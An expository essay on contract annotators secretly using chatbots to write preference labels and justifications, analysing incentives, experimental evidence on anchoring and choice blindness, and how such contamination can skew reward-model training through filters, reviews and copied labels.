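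The documents show that the problem is common enough to have written procedures. Reviewers check contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They may not tell the contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask one another whether AI wrote them, and one said that the answer is usually yes. But they only post examples that already look suspicious, and their agreement doesn't establish who wrote the text.

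These accounts don't show what share of annotators use language models. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, and the contractor who estimated the number caught said there were "tons" in a group of thousands. Suppose a company with 10,000 contractors has removed 300 of them, all of whom used AI. If reviewers catch nine in ten users, about 333 contractors (3.3 percent) used it, but if they catch only one in ten, the total is 3,000 (30 percent). Only the company could estimate how many users it misses, for instance by planting machine-written items among those that reviewers check.

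Removals can also include people who did nothing wrong, because a reviewer who judges by punctuation and repeated words will sometimes suspect a human writer. The witnesses aren't a random sample, since journalists look for people with something to tell. Someone who cheats may also believe that most colleagues do too. Still, several people who apparently did not know one another described the same practice at more than one company, and Mercor's statement confirms that it has rules against the practice and removes people who break them. These accounts make it hard to believe that annotators never do this, but they don't show whether it affects one label in a hundred or one in three.

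### Why annotators take the risk

A fixed price per item rewards speed. Suppose the lawyer in the contract case earns $30 for each comparison and spends 25 minutes reading the answers and checking the law, then 5 minutes writing her reason. She makes $60 an hour. If a model writes the reason and saves her four minutes, she makes about $69 an hour. If she pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits whatever it returns, the item might take three minutes, and she makes $600 an hour. Writing the reason most resembles the summarising task of 2023, but most of the extra pay comes from skipping the reading. In this example, she has a much stronger incentive to let a model make the judgment than to have it write only the reason.

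Hourly pay weakens this incentive, because finishing early earns less, but a time limit can bring it back. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert who goes by Victoria describes a contract for a leading AI laboratory in which the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and workers lost their pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time, so she also had to compete for tasks. An honest annotator who needs 30 minutes for a comparison and has 15 can rush it, finish it unpaid or get help.

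Fear of rejection gives careful annotators a reason to use a model too. Carol told New Scientist that she first used AI to check her work against the project's guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through a language model. Payment rules can increase this fear. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, Chinese platforms and companies often pay only after checking the work against preset standards, while American crowdsourcing platforms generally pay on submission.

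A justification is especially vulnerable to rejection because the reviewer reads it. If the lawyer writes "A wrong, statute gone", she has found the decisive fault, but a reviewer may send the item back as too short or badly written. A chatbot's fluent paragraph might be accepted even if it never mentions the statute. Annotators who write in a second language have more reason to worry about this. No known study measures how often reviewers reject sound labels because of clumsy prose.

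Rejected or slow items cost annotators more when their earnings are low and insecure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found British advertisements for Outlier that offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour, and pay could be lower still during onboarding. A study of 35 European Outlier workers by the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works, reported in La Nación, found that they earned an average of 1,214 euros a month on the platform and that many got 70 to 100 percent of their income from it.

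Annotators who depend on one platform for their income have a lot to lose from dismissal, which is a reason to obey the ban on language models. But dismissal is less of a threat if the work is likely to disappear anyway. An annotator who expects the project to end next week risks only a week's pay by cheating today. Alice complained that companies pay struggling people starvation wages and drop them without warning when a project ends, and argued that a company that wants good data should offer good contracts.

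Better pay may help, but it probably wouldn't end the practice, because well-paid annotators can also get bored with repetitive work. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported pay of more than $50 an hour on some assignments in this line of work. In the quoted explanation, the contractor who admitted to Cox that they had used AI cited needing "a little boost" and finding no joy in the work, and didn't mention money.

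These incentives aren't enough to convert the rate for summaries into a rate for preference data. The workers in 2023 weren't told not to use models, while many of today's expert annotators have signed contracts that forbid it and can lose their place on a project, which would lower the rate. But today's models can also do far more of the job than ChatGPT could in 2023, including the comparison itself, which would raise it. Companies that hire annotators could measure the rate better than outside researchers can, because they have the submissions, the completion times and sometimes screenshots.

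## Whether machine-written reasons change the annotator's judgment

Standard reward models aren't trained on annotators' justifications. A machine-written justification is therefore harmless to the reward model if the annotator chose the label herself before seeing any machine-written text and didn't change it afterwards.

In practice, the annotator might not form a judgment first and explain it afterwards. She may read the model's opinion before she has one of her own. She may pick the answer that is easier to defend in writing. Or she may choose response B, read a generated paragraph that doesn't quite support that choice, and change her rating to fit the text.

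In the preference study *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), people compared passages by human writers and by AI and had to explain their choices. The researchers excluded anyone who had used AI to write the explanations, because they thought such text would undermine the validity of the preferences. Whether this precaution is necessary depends on how much using AI to write explanations changes the labels.

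### Reading the model's view first

The clearest experiment on this question used a related task. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers make more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from community conversations. In the main part, five people read each of 200 quotes about health and vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes applied. A control group saw only the quotes. Other groups also saw GPT-4's suggested themes, either as a line of text, as the same line with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted options on the answer form. Annotators could ignore the suggestions.

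Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87 percent of them, depending on the format. All five annotators agreed on 8 percent of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and on 38 percent when the form highlighted them. A project that treats agreement between annotators as a sign of quality would have counted this increase as an improvement.

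The annotators don't seem to have clicked through carelessly. They took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, and they felt more confident in their answers.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against the annotators' majority labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

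When the team repeated the test with suggestions from Llama, Meta's open model, the annotators moved towards Llama instead, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models scored only 0.62 against each other. A suggestion could improve a label by reminding the annotator of a theme they overlooked, but where the models disagree, the labels that follow one and the labels that follow the other can't both be right. The shift also changed what the data appeared to show about people. Unassisted annotators found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19.

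More recently, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on eight datasets. One of these, Attune, contains pairs of chatbot replies and counts the one the original user preferred as correct. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale by Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and without the model's ranking. Another group worked through smaller questions prepared by Gemini 3 Flash, which had already filled in answers where it was confident.

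Overall accuracy barely changed. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5 percent of the time without help, 61.7 percent with Sonnet's rationales and 64.5 percent with Gemini's questions. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without help to 20.6 percent with Sonnet's help. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with Gemini's help. On items that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. These gains don't make up for the losses if a developer is paying people to notice what models miss. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons and don't prove that the assistance caused the differences.

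One of their preference items, which they picked as an illustration, shows how a reasonable-sounding rationale can mislead. A user had asked whether music can affect hormones badly. Both replies made the same four points, but A ended by asking whether these points resembled what the user had seen in the movie, while B had a generic opening and ending. The user preferred A, and so did all three raters who worked alone. Sonnet's rationale against A was that the question about a movie seemed out of place, and all three raters who read it chose B. The raters couldn't see the earlier conversation, where a movie may well have come up, but the user could, and the label was meant to record the user's preference.

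The wording of an argument can change people's judgments even when the argument contains no new facts. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o write arguments for and against possible answers to 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. They collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, on a five-point scale, and compared them with ratings from an earlier study that showed no arguments. An argument against the correct answer lowered that answer's average rating by 1.39 points in one set of questions and 1.08 in the other. An argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating by 0.47 and 0.45 points, respectively.

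When people saw arguments on both sides, correct answers still scored 0.75 and 0.65 points lower than with no argument. Even an argument for a correct answer lowered its rating slightly, perhaps because people wonder why something obvious needs defending. These are ratings of common sense, where nearly everyone is an expert, so arguments probably sway annotators on harder questions too.

The kind of help also seems to matter. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters saw different combinations of a model's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. When the model was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict together roughly halved the odds that a rater would answer correctly. The verdict alone, or help that included no verdict, had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. A verdict with a confidence score did have a significant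 effect, but it was hardly larger than some of the nonsignificant ones, so the line between these conditions isn't sharp.

An annotator who asks a chatbot "Which answer is better, and why?" gets a verdict with reasoning, the combination that harmed judgment most in those experiments. An annotator who has already chosen and asks "Explain why B is better" gets no competing verdict. The two requests can produce almost identical justifications, but the first poses a much greater risk to the label.

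### Choosing the side that is easier to justify

Requiring annotators to justify their choices can influence those choices even if they never see a model's opinion. Suppose the lawyer senses that B is sounder but would need twenty minutes to work out why. She could justify choosing A at once by citing its tidy headings. If the project pays per item, she has a financial reason to choose A, even though B seems sounder to her.

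*Bias in the Loop* (2025) offers indirect evidence for this. Annotators checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in. When they had to supply a correction for every entry they marked as wrong, they corrected significantly fewer entries and missed more errors, though they also made fewer unnecessary corrections. The researchers saw a weak tendency among annotators to underreport errors to save work. Preference annotation usually requires a reason for either choice, so the effort is more even, but one reason can still take much longer to find than the other.

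A chatbot could reduce this pressure. If it can defend either answer in seconds, a choice that is hard to explain takes no more effort to justify than an easy one, and the lawyer can follow her sense that B is sounder. This is probably the best case for allowing borrowed justifications, because experts often recognise quality before they can explain it. But the model must argue about equally well for both answers. A model that has missed the repeal will produce many reasons for A and few for B, so A will still be easier to defend. No known experiment has tested whether borrowed justifications make preference labels better or worse in this respect.

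### Changing the choice to fit the text

After choosing, the lawyer may find that the generated justification praises qualities she doesn't care about. She could rewrite it, submit it anyway or reconsider her choice. Research on writing assistance suggests that people don't rewrite much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. Edits were far rarer and smaller than expected, so the researchers changed their planned analysis for the first study and recorded only whether each writer had edited at all. Some paragraphs may already have matched the writers' opinions, so the scarcity of edits doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

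Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people keep track of their choices during preference annotation. The method comes from psychology experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap what a person chose and ask them to explain the choice. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. On half of the comparisons, the next page showed the chosen answer by itself, and participants were asked to justify it. For four comparisons per person, that page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice.

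Participants failed to report the swap in 182 of the 200 cases (91 percent), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate. The justifications in the undetected cases were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a reviewer couldn't have identified them by length or writing time.

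The 91 percent probably overstates how often this would happen in commercial work. Wu's page showed only one answer and had no A or B label, while professional tools often keep both answers visible. Some participants may also have noticed swaps without saying so, since 40 percent of all participants showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Even so, people who had read both answers a moment earlier often wrote reasons for the one they had rejected.

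Wu's experiment didn't change the original labels or test whether people would revise them. Earlier choice-blindness research that Wu cites suggests that defending a swapped choice can change later choices. In one experiment, people carried a reversed preference between faces into their next choices, and in another, reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If annotation works the same way, someone who submits dozens of generated paragraphs praising clear headings might start to choose answers with clear headings. This is speculation, but a project could test it by comparing an annotator's labels before and after a week of using generated justifications.

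### Human reasons can be invented too

These results also support an objection to worrying about borrowed justifications. People often don't know why they chose something, and if an annotator invents a justification after choosing, a chatbot's version only replaces one invention with another. Wu recalls an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people cited differences that didn't exist.

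Wu's analysis of the 200 justifications from the swapped comparisons partly addresses this question. Language models sorted the justifications by which answer their content came from, and Wu reports a manual check of the initial sorting.

| What the participant wrote | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they chose | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
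| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Described the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Wrote something too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In about a third of the cases, people described the answer they had chosen even though the page showed the other one. Their reasons, invented or not, contained information from their own reading, which a chatbot told to defend the displayed answer doesn't have. But 113 of the 200 justifications either described the wrong answer or were too vague to match any. A justification that fits its label is therefore weak evidence of why the annotator chose that answer, and not strong evidence that she chose it at all.

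Wu's results make justifications less valuable as explanations of people's choices, but they don't affect claims that a reviewer can check, such as the repeal of a statute. A model can also supply checkable facts, but the buyer then learns only what the model noticed. Less is lost when a model replaces a justification like "Good response. I like it", which contained almost nothing. The polished paragraph still does some harm, because it hides from the reviewer that the annotator had nothing specific to say.

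### When assistance helps

Model assistance doesn't always make annotation worse. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies on Meta's annotation platform. Meta openly gave annotators the model and tried to design it to improve their work. None of the studies involved choosing between two chatbot answers, but the annotators were professionals and the data was the kind Meta uses in production.

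In the first study, 46 annotators classified comments on social media posts. Half of them saw labels that a small model had already selected, along with its confidence scores. This half worked 12 percent faster than the others, and their accuracy was 96.5 percent, against 96.3 percent. Meta had trained the model on human labels for the same task, so its suggestions were usually good. The auditors whose labels served as the answer key had finished labelling before the experiment, so the model couldn't influence the key, unlike in Schroeder and colleagues' study. Annotators did worse with the model in one category. When they marked a comment as informative or insightful, they were right 62.5 percent of the time without the model and 40 percent with it.

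In the second study, 20 annotators answered questions about images, and half of them could have a version of Llama 3 draft an answer. They had to write their own answer in a separate box and were told not to copy the draft. Auditors who didn't know which answers were assisted rated the assisted answers more helpful in 26.0 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 22.9 percent, with the rest tied. Assisted and unassisted answers were almost equally honest overall, where honesty meant factual accuracy. But on questions about what was happening in a scene, assisted answers were rated more honest in 13.3 percent of comparisons and less honest in 46.7 percent. Annotators had included details that the model invented. Annotators with drafts also took 23 percent longer, though they said the drafts made the work less tiring.

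The third study used a language model to grade annotators' answers. Researchers at Meta reviewed its grades for 397 answers and agreed with all four grades 79.55 percent of the time. They saw the model's grades first and had to supply their own only if they disagreed, so they may have accepted some of the grades by default.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a rubber-stamp effect. An expert who checks an AI judge's verdict sees an answer before forming an opinion, and under time pressure can easily approve it. Dietz's plain-language version, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. The review note on a preference item is at the same risk if the reviewer asks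 a chatbot whether the work is acceptable before reading it.

Dietz thinks experts should have some help, because they get tired, overlook details and change their standards as they grade. She proposes that the expert decide what matters and the model do the repetitive searching. The expert reads answers in random order, without the names of the systems that produced them, and highlights passages or makes notes. The model then turns each note into a question to check against other answers, and the expert can edit the wording after seeing which passages match. The expert also marks each point as essential, desirable or something to avoid. The model isn't allowed to suggest what is relevant. In the contract case, the lawyer would record reliance on the repealed statute as a fault, and the model would look for it in every other answer to the same question. The tool is a prototype, so it isn't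 yet known how well it protects experts' judgment in practice.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, uses a simpler safeguard. Annotators see the model's output only after making their own initial judgment. The output can still help at that point. In one case, it included an inference that human annotators had missed, that an Italian speaker who said a dish didn't look vegetarian might be vegetarian. In the disputed cases that an expert reviewed, the original human labels were mostly correct but often covered only about half of what they should have. Coverage was low partly because these cases were disputed.

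The useful designs rely on a model that is good at the specific task, or they get the person's judgment before the model can influence it. A preference project could get the lawyer's judgment first by having her submit her label and a one-line reason, locking both, and then showing her a model's criticism. If she changed her mind, the project would store both labels, and the developer could decide which to use. A lawyer who secretly uses a chatbot may work in the same order, but the buyer has no record of it.

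## How machine-written reasons reach the reward model

The Bradley-Terry loss does not use written reasons, but projects use them to train other models, improve answers and decide which labels to keep. Machine-written reasons can affect a reward model through each of these uses. A language model can also influence the labels themselves.

| Path | What reaches the reward model | Does training on labels alone close it? |
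|---|---|---|
| Justifications serve as training targets | Claims about the answers, as text to imitate | Yes |
| Feedback guides edits | Rewritten answers, and preferences between rewrites | Yes, if the developer also leaves out the edits |
| Reviews decide which labels stay | A selection of labels, which may all be human | No |
| A model moves or makes the choice | The model's preference, recorded as a person's | No |

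Even if the annotator chose independently, a justification written by a language model is harmless to a reward model trained on labels alone only if nobody used that text to decide whether to keep her label.

### Justifications as training targets

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used preference annotation data to test how well human justifications train a reward model that writes a comparison before giving its verdict.

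The vendor, Scale AI, gave each pair of responses to three to five annotators, who worked independently. Each annotator chose one of seven options: Response 1 was much better, better or slightly better (recorded as −3, −2 and −1), Response 2 was better by the same degrees (3, 2 and 1), or neither response was valid. The team left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for differences. Each annotator also wrote a justification, on average about four sentences long.

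The team trained several versions of Llama 3.1 70B on this data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| One full justification per pair | 86.1 |
| Up to three full justifications per pair | 88.1 |
| Only the sentence that states the preference | 88.4 |
| Only the choice, "Response 1" or "Response 2" | 90.0 |
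| Labels, with the plain Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Labels, with the best Bradley-Terry variant | 94.1 |

The version that scored 94.1 had several advantages besides leaving out the text. It started from a model trained on separate helpfulness ratings, counted strong preferences more than slight ones, and used a technique that pushes the model's weights further in the direction training had moved them. Comparing the versions that scored 88.1 and 90.0 is the fairest test of the justifications, because both had to name the better answer in words.

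Wang and colleagues suspect that naming the better of two answers is harder than scoring each separately, because the model has to judge both and then compare them. They suggest that the bare choice beat the full justification because a model may work out why one answer is better more effectively on its own than when training ties its choice to a human explanation. They caution that their dataset was small, with about 6,600 tasks, and that annotators wrote in free form. A different subject, a larger dataset or more structured instructions could change the result.

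The scores by category are less discouraging for justifications. In the category that the team considers closest to its own data, the model must pick the better of a good answer and a great one. The version trained on full justifications scored 82.2 there, and the version trained on bare choices scored 80.0. The bare-choice version had its largest advantage on mathematics and code, where it scored 90.9 against 84.9. Human reasons may therefore have helped with the kind of comparison they described, although the two-point gap is small and the team reported the best of several checkpoints for each version.

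None of this shows that contaminated justifications do harm. The experiment varied how much of the justification the model learned from, not who wrote it, so no version was trained on text known to be machine-written.

The RewardBench score of 88.1 doesn't rule out harm. Language models may have written some of the justifications used in training, so the score may already reflect partly contaminated text. RewardBench also scores only the verdict, so a reward model could give worse reasons for the same verdicts and get the same score. A direct test would train one model on human justifications and another on a chatbot's, with the same labels, and compare them on pairs where an expert noticed something the chatbot missed. No known study has done this.

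One result does suggest how harm could arise. Going from one justification per pair to three raised the overall score by two points, which the team attributes to more varied reasoning. If three annotators get their justifications from the same chatbot, the texts will probably resemble one another, as the machine-written summaries of 2023 did, and the second and third will add less.

The paper contains no rule on annotators' use of AI. Its printed guidelines tell annotators to search the internet when they are unsure whether an answer is correct, but it includes only a few of the examples that annotators received. The team discarded the 7.6 percent of justifications that lacked a clear statement of preference instead of asking a language model to rewrite them, because the model might have invented something. This precaution wouldn't catch a justification that was already machine-written when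 the annotator submitted it.

Newer methods make more use of human reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards critique-writing models for choosing the right answer and also for making the same core arguments as a human critique. It measures the overlap with F1, which falls when a model omits one of the human's arguments or adds one of its own. Both models tested did better with this extra reward than with a reward for the right choice alone. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses human critiques to improve critique-writing reward models.

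With this method, a machine-written justification can do harm even when the label is correct. Suppose a reward model writes two critiques of the contract answers, and both choose B. One argues only that A relies on a repealed statute, while the other praises B's careful treatment of liability and its plain language. If the lawyer submitted her own reason, which was the repeal, the first critique gets full marks for overlap and the second gets none. If she submitted a chatbot's paragraph about careful treatment and plain language, the marks are reversed. She still chose B herself, and correctly, but training discourages the reward model from mentioning the repeal.

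### Feedback that turns into edits

People can also use written reasons to improve an answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected such feedback for *HelpSteer3* from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. The annotators assessed each answer separately instead of choosing between two, so the task is closely related to preference annotation but not the same.

Three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful an answer was. The team kept the feedback from the three who agreed most on helpfulness and gave it to different annotators, who edited the answer accordingly and summarised their changes. A language model then compared each summary with the feedback, and the team dropped any feedback the editor seemed to have ignored.

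The team used the results to train three models. One learned to write feedback by training on comments on about 82,000 answers, and another learned to edit answers in response to feedback. The third was a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to tell good edits from unsatisfactory ones. Some of the unsatisfactory edits left the answer unchanged, and in others the editor ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing.

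Suppose the feedback on answer A in the contract case came from a chatbot that missed the repeal and asked only for shorter paragraphs. The editor, a lawyer, notices the repeal and rewrites the analysis. Under this rule, his edit counts as a bad one. If someone later reworks the item and shortens the paragraphs as requested, the reward model learns to prefer that version to the lawyer's corrected analysis.

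The rule that editors must put the feedback ahead of their own opinions is reasonable when the feedback is good. Early in the project, editors often followed their own opinions, and those edits tended to shorten the answers, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. But the rule also gives whoever or whatever wrote the feedback authority over the editor.

One experiment compared editing with and without feedback. On Arena Hard, a test with difficult prompts, answers scored 85.0 before editing, 86.4 after a model edited them using feedback, and 84.5 after editing by a model trained on the same edits without the feedback. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, editing without feedback scored higher than editing with it, at 67.4 against 64.4. Feedback may therefore matter most for hard questions, which are also the ones projects hire experts for. However, the margins of error on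 Arena Hard overlap, and an AI judge did the scoring.

The team also tried openly machine-written feedback from a general-purpose model. This feedback was four to five times as long as feedback from the model trained on human examples. When the same general-purpose model did the editing in both cases, its own feedback led to a score of 84.6 on Arena Hard and the trained model's feedback led to 85.4. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it offers little support for the view that human examples make feedback much better. However, the scores come from an AI judge, which might also miss errors such as reliance on a repealed statute.

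Unlike the earlier paper, this one has an explicit rule that annotators could use the internet to check facts but were "prohibited from using LLMs". Both vendors took several measures to prevent LLM use. Any undisclosed use would clearly break the rule, but the ban and these measures don't establish how many annotators complied.

### Reviews that decide which labels stay

Projects often discard a large part of what annotators submit. For *HelpSteer2*, which preceded the preference dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of individual answers to train reward models. They required at least two human reviews of every annotation, in addition to automated checks. The vendor also removed the work of annotators whom it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Together, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

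Reviewers have a lot of influence when a project discards half of its data. Suppose 100 annotators compare the contract answers without help, and 70 choose B. The reviewers ask a chatbot whether each item is acceptable, and the chatbot prefers A. Following its advice, they keep all 30 labels for A but only 35 of the 70 for B. This shrinks the reward gap between B and A from log(70/30), or 0.85, to log(35/30), or 0.15.

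In general, let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer B, and let reviewers keep a share $k_B$ of the labels for B and $k_A$ of the labels for A. The reward gap then becomes

$$\log \frac{p\,k_B}{(1-p)\,k_A} = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + \log \frac{k_B}{k_A}.$$

If reviewers are equally strict with both choices, the last term is zero and the gap stays the same. Discarding half the labels at random, for example, costs money but doesn't favour either answer. A reviewer who lets a model decide which labels to keep can shift the gap even though people chose every remaining label, so checking those labels for machine authorship wouldn't reveal the problem.

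Machine-written reasons can also affect which preference judgments are selected to train the reward model. If reviewers reject terse human reasons and accept fluent machine-written ones, the chatbot's text influences the reward model even though that text is never part of the model's input.

Automatic filters can also favour copied labels. For each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. They dropped the pair if those three ratings differed by more than two points or if the rounded average was zero. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878.

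The table applies this filter to five invented ratings. Positive numbers favour Response 2.

| What the annotators did | Ratings | Ratings kept | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five judged for themselves | 3, 1, −1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | +1 |
| The last two copied a model's −1 | 3, 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 |

With honest ratings, the kept values average 1.33, which rounds to a slight preference for Response 2. When two annotators copy the model, their ratings match the one honest rating in favor of Response 1, and the filter discards the 3 and the 1 as outliers. The three kept ratings are identical, and the label switches to Response 1. A plain average of all five ratings would have been 0.2, which rounds to zero, so the project would have dropped the pair as uncertain.

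If only one of the two annotators copies the model, the filter either keeps Response 2 as the preferred response or drops the pair, depending on how it breaks ties. A filter like this can therefore remove the influence of a single copied rating but strengthen the influence of several ratings copied from the same model.

The filter improved the reward model's RewardBench score in the team's own tests. The model scored 93.7 with the filter, 92.7 when the team kept the pairs with widely differing ratings, and 92.3 when the team also used all the ratings instead of the closest three. This is good evidence that the filter removes ordinary mistakes, which tend to scatter. The team didn't test how it handles copied ratings, which are close together.

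### When a model's choice becomes the label

An annotator who delegates a judgment affects the label directly. Suppose that 70 percent of people who judge for themselves prefer B, while a language model always picks A. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels comes from the model, the share for B is

$$P(B) = 0.7\,(1-\alpha).$$

The formula gives the same result whether a few annotators always copy the model or many do so occasionally, as long as the same share of labels comes from the model. It also covers an annotator who changes her mind after reading the model's opinion, since that opinion then determines her label. The chance that two randomly chosen annotators agree is $P(B)^2 + (1-P(B))^2$.

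| Share of labels from the model | Share for B | Reward gap, B minus A | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 2/7 (about 0.29) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.455 | −0.18 | 0.50 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.14 | −1.82 | 0.76 |

Copying weakens the preference for B but doesn't reverse it up to a share of two sevenths. Above that share, the reward model gives A the higher score, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers like A. A share of 0.35 seems possible, since it is close to the estimated share of machine-written summaries in the 2023 crowd-work experiments, although those experiments used a different task.

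Collecting more labels for each pair doesn't solve the problem. A majority of three annotators chooses B 78 percent of the time with no copying, but only 43 percent of the time with a copying share of 0.35.

The agreement rate doesn't reliably reveal copying either. As copying increases, agreement falls and then rises again. At a copying share of four sevenths, agreement is 0.58, the same as in the clean data, although the labels now favour A as strongly as people really favour B. At a share of 0.80, agreement is much higher than in the clean data. High agreement therefore doesn't show that data is clean, and separating copying from real agreement requires scores that use more information than the agreement rate.

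Vendors that remove annotators for low agreement could make the data worse. At a copying share of 0.80, someone who copies the model agrees with 86 percent of the other labels for this pair, while someone who judges independently agrees with 36 percent on average, so the honest annotator looks careless. This reversal starts at a copying share of two sevenths, the same point at which the reward gap reverses. Below that share, copiers have lower agreement than honest annotators on pairs that the model gets wrong. But on pairs where the model's choice matches the majority's, copiers always agree with others more than honest annotators do, so even an occasional copier may have a good overall record.

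Copying changes the reward gap even when the model is right. If the model always picks B and supplies 35 percent of the labels, the share for B rises to 0.805 and the gap from 0.85 to 1.42. A developer might welcome the larger gap on a factual matter such as the repeal. On a question of taste, however, the reward model would treat a moderate preference as a strong one and give less weight to the people who disagree.

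These calculations assume that everyone copies the same choice, but annotators may use different chatbots, and the same chatbot may answer differently on another day. Errors that vary partly cancel out across a large dataset. The calculations apply best to consistent errors, such as overrating answers with tidy headings, because a reward model can learn these errors from many pairs and repeat them when it scores new answers.

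### Judges that favour related models

Such a consistent error may come from the relationship between the judging model and the models it judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied AI judges that favour models trained on data from the judge or a related model. Their main experiments involved no human annotators. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. They then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

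Their score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Let $W_{\text{own}}$ be the student's win rate with its teacher as judge, and $\bar{W}$ the average of that win rate and the one it gets from the other student's teacher. The advantage is

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}},$$

and the preference leakage score averages it over the two students. For example, if each student wins 60 percent of comparisons before its own teacher and 40 percent before the other one, the average win rate is 50 percent and the score is 20 percent.

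| How the judge is related to the source of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| It is the same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Both belong to the same series of a model family | 8.9% |
| They belong to different series of a model family | 2.8% |

These figures compare students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The effect was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so a shared origin doesn't always produce a bias. When Li and colleagues mixed a model's answers with human-written ones, the bias grew with the share of machine-written data, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

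Most of their experiments trained students on a model's answers, whereas an annotator who delegates a judgment to a model passes on only the model's choice. In one test closer to that case, the team had the large models choose between pairs of answers and trained the students on those choices by direct preference optimization. The score fell to 5.2 percent, which suggests that choices alone transmit much less of a model's taste than full answers do. Every label in that test came from a model, so a partly contaminated dataset might show an even smaller effect. The judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

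Suppose a contractor asks ChatGPT whether its own answer or one from a rival company's model is better. ChatGPT may favour its own answer, and the contractor then submits that verdict as a human preference. In training, both answers often come from versions of the same model, so neither is more closely related to ChatGPT, but it may still favour the one more typical of its own style. The reward model would learn to score this style higher, as if people preferred it, and reinforcement learning would make it more common. This is an inference from experiments on AI judges, as no known study has measured preference leakage through human annotators.

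Both the contractor and the chatbot would have trouble noticing the bias. When Li and colleagues asked the large models whether an answer came from their own student, most did about as well as guessing. The bias seems to depend partly on style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the bias score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The bias was also greater on subjective questions, for which developers rely most on human labels, than on mathematical ones.

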